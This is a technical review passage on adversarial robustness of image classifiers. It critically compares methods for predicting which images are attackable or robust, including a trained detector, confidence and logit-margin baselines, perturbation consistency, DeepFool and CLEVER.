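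Raina and Gales compared the detector with two baselines that use confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its predicted class. Low confidence suggests that an image is attackable, and high confidence suggests that it is robust. One baseline uses the target model's confidence, and the other combines the confidence of the three seen models.

The comparison is uneven in both directions. The target's confidence comes from a model the detector is never given. But the detector was trained on FGSM results for 10,000 images, while neither baseline was trained on any attack results.

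### Four definitions of an attackable image

Raina and Gales scored all three methods under four definitions of "attackable", which they call all, uni, spec and vspec. The table shows which images count under each.

| Attackable on the target? | Attackable on how many of the three seen models? | all | uni | spec | vspec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | 1 or 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
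| yes | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | any number | no | no | no | no |

The "all" setting tests most directly whether the detector works on a new model, since only the target's behaviour counts. In the "uni" setting, three of the four conditions concern models the detectors trained on. A detector could do well there by identifying what is attackable on the seen models, even if it predicted little about the target. The target's own confidence has the opposite problem, because it contains no direct information about the other three models.

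### Results for attackable images

These are the F1 scores in the matched evaluation, where FGSM also supplied the test labels.

| Setting | Dataset | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| all | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| uni | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| uni | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
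| spec | CIFAR-10 | 0.239 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| spec | CIFAR-100 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.271 |
| vspec | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| vspec | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The detector had the highest score on universally attackable images in both datasets. In the "all" setting, it also scored highest on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the target's own confidence scored slightly higher. Using that confidence requires running the target, but it needs no detector or seen models.

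Raina and Gales give no error bars. By a rough calculation, the choice of 10,000 test images alone gives each of the larger scores a standard error of about 0.004 to 0.006. The detector beats the seen models' confidence by 0.002 (all, CIFAR-10) and 0.004 (uni, CIFAR-100), differences that could easily be chance. Its other two leads in these settings, 0.039 (uni, CIFAR-10) and 0.023 (all, CIFAR-100), are too large for the choice of test images to explain. This calculation leaves out the further variation that would come from retraining the classifiers or the detectors.

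Each score also uses the cut-off that gave the best result on the test labels. This favours all three methods alike, so it doesn't spoil the comparison. But a developer with a new target would have no labels and would have to guess the cut-off, so the scores overstate how well any of the methods would work in practice.

A best F1 can't be lower than the score for flagging every image, so if the lowest score in a row is F, the share of that kind of image is at most F/(2 − F). In the "all" setting on CIFAR-10, F is 0.681, so at most 52 per cent of the test images were attackable on the Wide ResNet. If the true share was close to that, flagging everything would have scored nearly as well as the detector. The detector's lead over flagging everything is more certain in the "uni" setting, where it must be at least 0.039 on both datasets.

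For the same reason, the very low vspec scores are good evidence that the four models share weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, no more than about 30 of the 10,000 test images can have been attackable on the Wide ResNet but on none of the seen models. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, there would be about 430 such images if 5 per cent of images were attackable on each model, and about 625 if half were. This evidence is more direct than evidence from transfer attacks because it comes from minimum perturbations measured separately on each model.

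### Results for robust images

The detector's largest advantage was in finding universally robust images.

| Setting | Dataset | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| all | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| uni | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| uni | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| spec | CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.422 |
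| spec | CIFAR-100 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| vspec | CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| vspec | CIFAR-100 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Raina and Gales conclude that the detector is particularly good at finding universally robust images, and the precision-recall curves support this, since it leads over a wide range of cut-offs. But such images were rare. The lowest scores, 0.030 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on CIFAR-100, imply that at most about 150 of the 10,000 test images were universally robust on CIFAR-10 and 130 on CIFAR-100. Even with so few, the detector's lead on CIFAR-100 is far too wide to be sampling error. Its score of 0.565 is still far from reliable, though. If precision and recall were equal, 43 or 44 of every 100 images it flagged would not be universally robust.

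On CIFAR-10, both confidence baselines beat the detector by almost 0.07 in the "all" setting. So for a developer who cares only about the target, the detector was the worst of the three methods at finding robust images on CIFAR-10 but by far the best on the other dataset.

It isn't clear why the encoding is so much more useful than confidence for universally robust images. The detector may have mostly learned which classes are robust. FGSM steps as large as 0.39 distort an image heavily, and a network may put many heavily distorted images into the same few classes. Images that already belonged to those classes would keep their label and count as robust. The detector can easily identify an image's class from the encoding, whereas confidence doesn't reveal it.

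This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by scoring each image with the share of robust images in its predicted class, as measured on the validation set. If this score did nearly as well as the detector, the detector would have learned little about individual images. The two confidence baselines can't test this because neither uses the class.

### What "unseen" means in these tests

Raina and Gales describe their task as finding attackable samples in an unseen dataset for an unseen target model. The unseen dataset is the test split of the dataset that supplied the detector's training images, so it contains new images from the same classes. The tables don't show whether a detector trained on CIFAR-10 would work on photographs from another source.

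Raina and Gales also test only one target, the Wide ResNet. They had four trained classifiers, so they could have used each in turn as the target and the other three as seen models. The spread of the results would have shown how much they depend on the choice of target. The Wide ResNet is a fairly easy choice because one of the seen models, ResNeXt, is also a residual network. All four classifiers are convolutional, and their code and saved parameters came from one public collection, bearpaw's *pytorch-classification*. The reported accuracies for VGG, ResNeXt and the Wide ResNet are within 0.3 percentage points of those in the collection, which suggests ordinary training. A vision transformer or an adversarially trained model would be a harder test.

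The labels raise a separate doubt, because FGSM is a weak attack and the paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the usual reference budget of 8/255, and 0.39 is about 99/255. Many developers first divide the pixel values by each colour channel's standard deviation, roughly 0.2 to 0.25, which would make the thresholds only about 3/255 and 20/255 to 25/255.

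The accuracy of the labels depends on which of these is right. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. Of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, 34.9 per cent withstood the attack at 4/255, 6.3 per cent at 8/255 and 0.05 per cent at 16/255. At 13/255, PGD would probably succeed on nearly every image, yet FGSM left at least 48 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images without the "attackable" label on the Wide ResNet. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, most of those images probably lacked the label only because the attack was weak. If the pixels were rescaled, the labels would be much more accurate.

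FGSM also takes so little compute that the matched evaluation is a slightly odd test of a predictor. The attack needs one gradient, then one forward pass for each step size. The detector needs a forward pass through each of three classifiers. Anyone who has the target model can therefore measure the FGSM label directly with about as much compute as it takes to predict it.

Someone without the target could run FGSM on the three seen models and flag the images that are attackable on all of them. This would catch every universally attackable image, by definition, and would wrongly flag only images that aren't attackable on the target. The detector in effect approximates this procedure, so the procedure would have been a natural baseline, but Raina and Gales compare the detector only with a confidence baseline. A trained detector makes more sense when the labels come from an attack that takes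 thousands of passes per image.

### Other estimators tested across models

The same approach has had some success on text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* used two datasets, four models and four attacks, and found that a trained detector identified attackable and robust samples for an unseen target model much better than the models' uncertainty did. Raina is also the first author of that study, so it extends the method to new data but is not an independent check.

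Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, describe the image detector and still call measures of attackability scarce. They did not rerun it. Their objection is that it depends on having trained classifiers for the task, which may not be available in fields such as medical imaging. The alternative they propose, object texture intensity, uses only the image x:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{C \times H \times W}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{object}(x) \odot (f * x)\,\big\|_1$$

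The filter f responds to sharp changes in brightness, and object(x) is a mask that equals 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the filter's output by the mask keeps only the texture on the object. The score is the sum of the absolute values of this product, divided by the size of the image (C colour channels, H rows and W columns). If an object fills 10 per cent of a greyscale image and the average absolute filter response on it is 0.2, the score is 0.02, and if it fills 40 per cent with the same texture, the score is 0.08. Liang and colleagues expect images with low scores, which have small or faint objects, to be easier to attack. The measure doesn't use the attacked classifier, but it may use another trained model, because the mask can come from either a person or a separate network trained to find the main object.

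Like the detector, this measure gives an image the same score for every target, but Liang and colleagues tested it on far more targets. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, used a surrogate to build attacks on the lowest-scoring tenth, and tried them on eight ordinary targets, including several transformers. With an L-infinity budget of 10/255, these attacks succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often than attacks on randomly chosen images. The gain was 12.2 points on six adversarially trained targets, a kind that Raina and Gales's experiments didn't include. This suggests that some of what makes an image weak carries over even to defended models.

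The evidence has two weaknesses. Liang and colleagues compare their measure only with random selection, in a single run, so the results don't show whether it does better than confidence or the trained detector. Their formula also counts an attack as successful whenever the target's answer differs from the true label, including when the target was already wrong before the attack. Small, faint objects are probably harder to recognise even without an attack. If the target were wrong on 20 per cent of all images and 40 per cent of the low-scoring ones, and attacks succeeded on half of the images it got right in each group, the success rates would be 60 and 70 per cent. The low-scoring images would appear 10 points easier to attack, although those the target got right before the attack were no easier.

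In a smaller test on 1,000 images, Liang and colleagues ran two attacks that query the target model, and low-scoring images needed smaller perturbations. This comes closer to testing attackability because it measures how large a change is needed to fool the target.

Wang and colleagues studied a trained estimator with several combinations of models, but it estimates how often a classifier stays correct under random noise whose distribution is unknown. The estimator searches for the most damaging distribution within a budget. A small network takes features of the image from a classifier, called the feature extractor, and outputs the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. The estimator draws perturbations from this mixture and records the share that leave the prediction correct.

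The table gives this share, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. It counts only images that the target classified correctly without noise.

| Features taken from | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: WRN-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.27 | 80.12 | 74.99 | 77.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.41 | 86.81 | 86.03 | 86.09 |
| VGG-16 | 76.60 | 80.66 | 74.47 | 77.84 |
| WRN-50 | 82.40 | 84.21 | 79.79 | 81.32 |

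A lower number means that the estimator found more damaging noise. For two of the four targets, features from ResNet-18 led to more damaging noise than the target's own features did, so an estimator can work with features from another model. But changing the feature extractor moves the estimate for a given target by 7 to 12 points, while changing the target moves it by at most about 6 points for a given extractor. The absolute numbers therefore depend more on the estimator than on the target, although VGG-16 comes out as the least robust target and ResNet-50 as the most robust with every extractor.

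The target models also don't seem to have been unseen in Raina and Gales's sense. Training adjusts the noise to reduce the evaluated classifier's own logit margin, so the estimator has learned from the target even when its features come from another model. The numbers are averages over the whole test set, so two estimators could both give 80 per cent for a model while identifying different images as fragile.

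## When is the model's own confidence a good enough guide?

In Raina and Gales's experiments, the trained detector often barely beat the target model's own confidence, if at all, and the model already produces that confidence with every prediction. If confidence reliably ranked inputs by their distance to the decision boundary, anyone with access to the model would not need a detector. How well confidence ranks them seems to depend largely on how the model was trained.

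### Why a confident prediction can be easy to overturn

An attacker can overturn even a large logit margin, the winning class's lead over its closest rival, if that lead shrinks quickly as the input changes. Close to an input x, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$d(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}$$

where m(x) is the logit margin and the norm of its gradient is the fastest rate at which a small perturbation can reduce it. Suppose one photograph has a margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 40, and another has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 10. The first lies about 0.1 from the boundary and the second about 0.2. The model is more confident about the first photograph, which is nevertheless the more attackable of the two.

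This estimate is exact only if the margin falls at a constant rate. A guarantee requires the margin's maximum rate of change in the surrounding region, called the local Lipschitz constant, L. No perturbation smaller than m(x)/L that stays in the region can change the prediction. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind.

A model's logit margin misranks inputs by their distance to the decision boundary only if the model is steeper around some inputs than others. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a sample can have an arbitrarily large logit margin even though the logits around it change arbitrarily steeply, and they present this as a weakness of using the margin to choose samples. But the classifier in their proof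 is linear and equally steep everywhere, so its logit margin ranks all inputs perfectly by distance to the boundary.

Margins from different models are not comparable. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger without moving the decision boundary, so a margin of 4 may be large for one model and small for another.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, gave a name to the property that rules out misranking. A model is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

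$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2)$$

where d_in is the minimum perturbation and d_out is the logit margin.

The last layer of a deep classifier gives some reason to hope for this property. Each logit is a linear function of the encoding, so the boundary between classes i and j is flat in the space of encodings. An encoding's distance to it is

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}$$

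where z_i and z_j are the two logits, w_i and w_j are the weights that produce them, and q is the norm that pairs with the one used for distance. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the denominator is constant and the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary. Real weight vectors only roughly satisfy this condition, but that seems to matter little. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact distance between the encoding and the boundary instead of the logit margin, the Kendall correlation with the minimum perturbation changed by at most 0.04. What matters more is whether distances between encodings reflect distances between images.

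Ngnawé and colleagues use a single threshold ε, so every sample is either attackable (its minimum perturbation is at most ε) or robust. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, there is a cut-off λ on the logit margin that perfectly separates the attackable samples from the robust ones.

To prove the first half, take any finite set of samples and let λ be the logit margin of the attackable sample farthest from the boundary. Every other attackable sample is at least as close to the boundary, so by margin consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust sample is farther away, so its logit margin is above λ.

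The two photographs illustrate the second half. At ε = 0.15, only the photograph at distance 0.1 is attackable. Its logit margin is 4, so any cut-off high enough to flag it also flags the robust photograph, whose margin is 2. One misranked pair is enough to ensure that, for some ε, no cut-off separates the attackable inputs from the robust ones perfectly.

The proof would work for any score, because it uses no special property of logits. Its argument is just that a score must rank samples perfectly to separate them perfectly at every threshold. The theorem doesn't show whether any real model comes close to such a ranking.

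Smoothness alone does not guarantee a good ranking. Suppose the logit margin can never change by more than 10 per unit of distance. An input 0.1 from the boundary can then have any margin up to 1, and an input 0.2 away can have any margin up to 2. If the closer input had a margin of 0.9 and the farther one 0.5, both would be within these limits, but ranking by margin would wrongly put the farther input closer to the boundary.

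### Evidence from adversarially trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models in L-infinity, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection. They used FAB, an attack that searches for the closest point on the decision boundary, to estimate the minimum perturbation for all 10,000 test images. To check these estimates, they compared each model's accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 with the share of images that the model classified correctly and that had an estimated minimum perturbation above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, so the FAB estimates are probably reliable at that threshold.

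The table shows how well the logit margin predicted these distances, including in smaller tests on L2 models and ImageNet. The last column gives the share of robust samples wrongly flagged as attackable when the cut-off is set to catch 95 per cent of the attackable ones.

| Models | Threshold | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Robust samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models | 8/255, L-infinity | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
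| 13 CIFAR-100 models | 8/255, L-infinity | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10 model from Ding and colleagues | 8/255, L-infinity | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 model from Xu and colleagues | 8/255, L-infinity | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 10 CIFAR-10 models | 0.5, L2 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| 5 ImageNet models (1,000 images) | 4/255, L-infinity | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

A Kendall correlation of 0.75 means that the logit margin and the minimum perturbation put 87.5 per cent of sample pairs in the same order. That is good for a score computed without running an attack, but well short of strict margin consistency. If half of the samples are attackable and the logit margin wrongly flags 20 per cent of the robust ones, about 83 per cent of the flagged samples are attackable. This would be good enough to decide which samples to attack or verify more thoroughly, but not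 to certify any sample as safe.

Differences in robustness between classes don't seem to explain the result, because Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation remained strong within each class on a strongly margin-consistent model.

The two exceptions are harder to explain. Ding and colleagues (2020) trained one with MMA, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training samples. (One table in the paper mistakenly credits this model to Wu and colleagues.) Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the other with a method that also tries to increase the distances directly. Such training may weaken the correlation between distance and logit margin, but it doesn't always do so, since an L2 model from Ding and colleagues had a correlation of 0.66. Low robustness is not the cause. Xu and colleagues' model had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 models in L-infinity,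 and the CIFAR-100 model with the lowest accuracy under attack, 19 per cent, had a correlation of 0.83.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the encoder preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The steepness of the logit margin would then be about the same for every image, so misranking would be rare. They report that the distance between an image and its closest adversarial example correlates with the distance between their encodings, which in turn correlates with the logit margin. This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't show why some training methods produce such encoders and others don't.

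### Learning a pseudo-margin

If the logit margin ranks samples poorly, the encoding may still contain the information needed to rank them. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the minimum perturbation from the encoding, and called its output a pseudo-margin. They used 5,000 training images whose minimum perturbations they had measured with an attack, and held back 1,000 of these for validation.

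| Model | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Robust samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

The pseudo-margin is a large improvement, but both correlations are still lower than those of the other 30 models. Like Raina and Gales's detector, it uses a classifier's encoding, but it predicts a distance rather than a yes-or-no label and is trained using attacks on the same model that it will be used on. Its success is evidence that encodings contain more information about attackability than the final scores do, but doesn't show whether the pseudo-margin would transfer to an unseen model.

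### Estimating robust accuracy from a few hundred attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test samples that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin to estimate it without attacking the whole test set. They attack a random subset, then choose the logit-margin cut-off λ that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy. They estimate robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of samples that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above λ.

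With 500 of the 10,000 images attacked, the estimates were close to the published figures for the strongly margin-consistent models but inaccurate for the two exceptions. With 300 images, the average error was already below 2 percentage points for most models.

However, attacking a random sample of images and reporting the share that survive is simpler and does almost as well. If a model's robust accuracy is 50 per cent, this method's average error is about 2.3 percentage points with 300 images and about 1.8 with 500. The logit margin should improve on this because it adds information about the unattacked images, but the improvement may be small. Ngnawé and colleagues don't report this comparison.

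The cut-off is probably more useful for new data. Developers can apply the chosen cut-off to unlabelled images to estimate how many are attackable, using one forward pass per image. The initial attacks also give an estimate of the Kendall correlation, which changed little with the size of the subset. Developers can therefore check with fairly little computation whether the logit margin is a good guide for their own model before they rely on it.

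### Is uncertainty an inadequate proxy?

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy" for a sample's distance to the decision boundary. This seems to contradict the results of Ngnawé and colleagues, but the two studies differ in at least three ways.

Raina and Gales's classifiers appear to have had ordinary training, while Ngnawé and colleagues studied only adversarially trained models. A strong correlation found after adversarial training may not hold after ordinary training, which doesn't discourage the logits from being much steeper around some images than others.

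The scores also differ, because Raina and Gales used the probability of the predicted class, which may not rank samples in the same order as the logit margin. For example, a model might give one image a probability of 0.50 for the predicted class and 0.05 for each of ten others, and give a second image 0.60 for the predicted class and 0.40 for one other class. The second image has the higher confidence, but its logit margin is only ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, compared with ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 for the first. This can't happen with two classes, because either score determines the other.

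Rounding may also affect the probabilities. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 is stored as exactly 1. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, this happens once the logit margin passes about 17, so confidence can't rank samples with larger margins. This may be one reason why confidence did so badly at finding universally robust images, although Raina and Gales's results don't show whether it is.

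Finally, the studies predict different things. Ngnawé and colleagues use a model's logit margin to predict attackability on that same model. Raina and Gales focus mainly on samples that are attackable on all four of their models, or robust on all four. A single model's confidence is less suited to predicting this, but the target model's confidence nearly matched their detector at finding images attackable on the target alone.

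Raina and Gales's conclusion is therefore too broad. They show that confidence is a poor way to find images that resist attack on several ordinary models. But they don't report a rank correlation between confidence and distance, and they measured the distances with a weak attack, FGSM. The logit margin is probably somewhat useful for ordinary models too, since it helped predict transfer in Ozbulak and colleagues' study. A direct test would compare the logit margins of ordinary models with distances from a strong attack, as Ngnawé and colleagues did for adversarially trained models.

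### Does testing small changes add information?

Confidence describes the model's output at a single point. Perturbation consistency instead measures whether a prediction survives mild changes to the input. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined a version with six changes: a rotation of 2 degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their score is

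$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

where S is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and D is the average change in the highest probability. If five of the six changes preserve the class and the highest probability moves by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

Kalita and Singh used the score to find misclassified images, and it did worse than the model's confidence, measured as its highest softmax probability. On convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the score had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. On 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.904 for the score and 0.920 for confidence.

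They explain this with an inequality. If a change to the input moves the logits by a vector Δ and alters the predicted class, then

$$m(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

For example, the smallest logit change Δ that erases a lead of 4 lowers the winning logit by 2 and raises the rival's by 2, so Δ has a length of √8, or about 2.83. Whether the prediction flips therefore depends on the logit margin, which the model has already computed, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

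This result is about whether predictions are correct, and it may not hold for attackability. Two images with the same logit margin can be equally likely to be misclassified yet lie at different distances from the boundary, because distance also depends on how steeply the margin changes. In the convolutional networks, the movement of the logits under mild changes had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02), so it might supply some of the missing information. But mild changes rarely push an image in the direction an attacker would choose, so this movement may be a poor measure of steepness in that direction. Kalita and Singh did not measure minimum perturbations, so their results can't show whether logit movement helps predict attackability.

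Asante and colleagues try to measure steepness more directly, by dividing the change in the logits under a random augmentation by the size of the change to the image. They prove that this ratio can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant if the augmented image lies within the neighbourhood in question. But their augmentations include mirror images, which usually lie far outside any perturbation budget. Steepness alone can also be as misleading as the margin alone. A photograph with a margin of 12 and a gradient norm of 40 is four times as steep as the photograph with a margin of 2 and a norm of 10, but it lies farther from the boundary, at a distance of 0.3 rather than 0.2.

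Kalita and Singh use their inequality to certify images whose predicted class should survive all six changes. They measure how far the changes move the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images, then set a cut-off on the logit margin. The cut-off is chosen so that an image has at most a 5 per cent chance of being certified and yet flipped by one of the changes. In each of 84 runs, this happened for at most 0.3 per cent of images. The certificate covers only the six changes, not deliberate attacks, and it is often too conservative to be useful. It covered 63.5 per cent of images for vision transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, but only 1.2 per cent for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

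### Where the logit margin may fail

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two samples at the same distance from the boundary can still differ in how much of their surroundings is unsafe. The logit margin can at best predict that distance. Checking for margin consistency also requires successful attacks on enough samples, which could be a problem for a model that is very hard to attack.

Very long training could also make the logit margin unreliable. When training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training data, its encodings of the images in each class can contract towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. If the contraction were complete, images in the same class would have the same logit margin whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks do not collapse completely, and that the remaining differences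 may be enough to rank the images.

There is also little evidence outside standard image datasets. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* applies the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tissue and reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. They measure how well the logit margins agree with the model's encodings, not with distances found by an attack, so they don't show that slides with small margins are easier to attack.

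Someone may also alter an input to make it look safe. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs crafted this way for future research, but they did examine adversarial examples produced by FAB. For every model in that comparison, at least 99 per cent of these examples had logit margins below the cut-off for attackable samples, so the score would have flagged nearly all of them.

FAB's examples are an easy case because the attack stops at the closest point it finds across the boundary. An attacker with budget to spare can push further into the wrong class. Kalita and Singh ran PGD on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks and used confidence to tell clean images from attacked ones, treating low confidence as a sign of attack. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, but theirs was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, which means that at the larger budget the attacked images almost always had higher confidence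 than the clean ones.

Adversarial training should limit this problem. An adversarial example within ε of the original image is also within ε of the decision boundary, so its logit margin can't exceed Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. For an L2 distance of ε = 0.5, this limit is 5 if L is 10 and 20 if L is 40. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same reasoning to detect altered inputs. The limit is useful only if many clean images have margins above it, which is less likely when L is large.

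Perturbation consistency did better than confidence against ordinary PGD, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with a method that also rewards stable predictions. With a heavy weight on stability, the AUROC at 8/255 fell to 0.05, but only 9 per cent of attacks changed the prediction. They conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model while keeping its prediction stable. The results were less reassuring with a lighter weight, where 86 per cent of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was only 0.67.

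## Can the distance to the decision boundary be calculated from the clean input?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can use gradients to measure how steeply the logit margin changes around an input, which the margin alone doesn't show. Several methods estimate each input's distance from the boundary by combining the margin with gradients, and none of them needs training on attacked samples.

### One linear step, or several

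The simplest calculation is the first-order estimate from the previous section, the logit margin divided by the norm of its gradient. With more than two classes, the boundary with the runner-up class isn't always the nearest. Suppose the runner-up's logit trails the top one by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, while a third class trails by 3 and its gap closes at a rate of 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the third class's boundary is nearer. A careful estimate therefore needs a gradient for every rival class.

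The first-order estimate can be larger or smaller than the minimum perturbation, and it can be far too large where the gradient almost vanishes. A margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 0.001 give an estimated distance of 4,000, but two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 55 apart in L2. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that vanishing gradients made FGSM much less effective at measuring the distance to the decision boundary from points far from the training data.

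*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that corrects the estimate by repeating it from each new point. Suppose the margin at distance r along the steepest direction is 1 − 2r + 0.75r². It starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 2, so the first step is 0.5. There the margin is still 0.19 but falls at a rate of only 1.25, so the second step adds 0.15. A third step brings the total to 0.666, and the true crossing is at 0.667. The attack then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent to push the input across the boundary.

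DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3 per cent of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds per image to compute. An older optimisation attack averaged 2.4 per cent and took over 50 seconds per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

Only DeepFool's first step uses the clean input alone. Later steps run the model on altered inputs, so DeepFool is an attack rather than a prediction. It is fast enough that some active-learning methods use it to choose which samples to label.

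### How CLEVER estimates a lower bound

CLEVER approaches the distance from the other side. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the earlier Lipschitz guarantee to each rival class, which gives a safe distance of

$$\beta = \min\left(\min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\right)$$

Here f_c and f_j are the logits of the predicted class c and a rival class j, and L_j is the largest gradient norm of the margin f_c − f_j within a radius R of the input. If the margin is 1 and its gradient norm is 2 at the input but rises to a maximum of 4 within that radius, the boundary can't be closer than 0.25.

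The difficulty is finding L_j, since nobody can search every point around an image with thousands of pixel values. CLEVER samples gradients at random points instead. The largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the true maximum, so Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate how much larger the maximum might be. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 points and keep the largest gradient norm from each batch. If gradient norms have an upper limit, the distribution of such maxima should approach a reverse Weibull distribution, whose cumulative form is

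$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \quad \text{for } y < a$$

and 1 for larger y. (This c sets the curve's shape and has nothing to do with the class c.) Weng and colleagues fit a, b and c to the 500 maxima and take the upper limit a as their estimate of L_j.

They support this choice with a goodness-of-fit test, which rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for fewer than 7 per cent of images in every setting and for almost none in most settings. This is weaker support than it appears, because a well-calibrated test at the 5 per cent level they used should reject about 5 per cent of perfect fits. Rejecting almost none suggests that the test was too lenient, as happens when the same data are used to estimate the curve's parameters and to test its fit. A curve can also fit most of the maxima well but have the wrong endpoint.

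The sampling radius is another concern. In all their experiments, Weng and colleagues sample uniformly within a radius R of 5 around the image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so practically every L2 sample is more than 4.95 from the image. Yet an attack on one of their CIFAR-10 networks needed an average perturbation of 0.195. The sampled gradients therefore come from points about 25 times as far from the image as the boundary is.

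CLEVER is also slow. One batch took 5.0 seconds on ResNet-50 with a 2017-era graphics card, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and one rival class. Computing the 512,000 gradients in those batches takes just over a million forward and backward passes, about 85 times as many as the largest attack ensemble that Scionis and colleagues tested. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, but even 50 take more than eight times as many passes as that ensemble.

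### Why the result is not a certificate

If sampling misses the steepest point, CLEVER's "lower bound" can be higher than the true distance. Suppose the estimate of L in the example above is 3 instead of the true value, 4. The supposedly safe distance becomes 0.33, but a perturbation of 0.3 might change the prediction.

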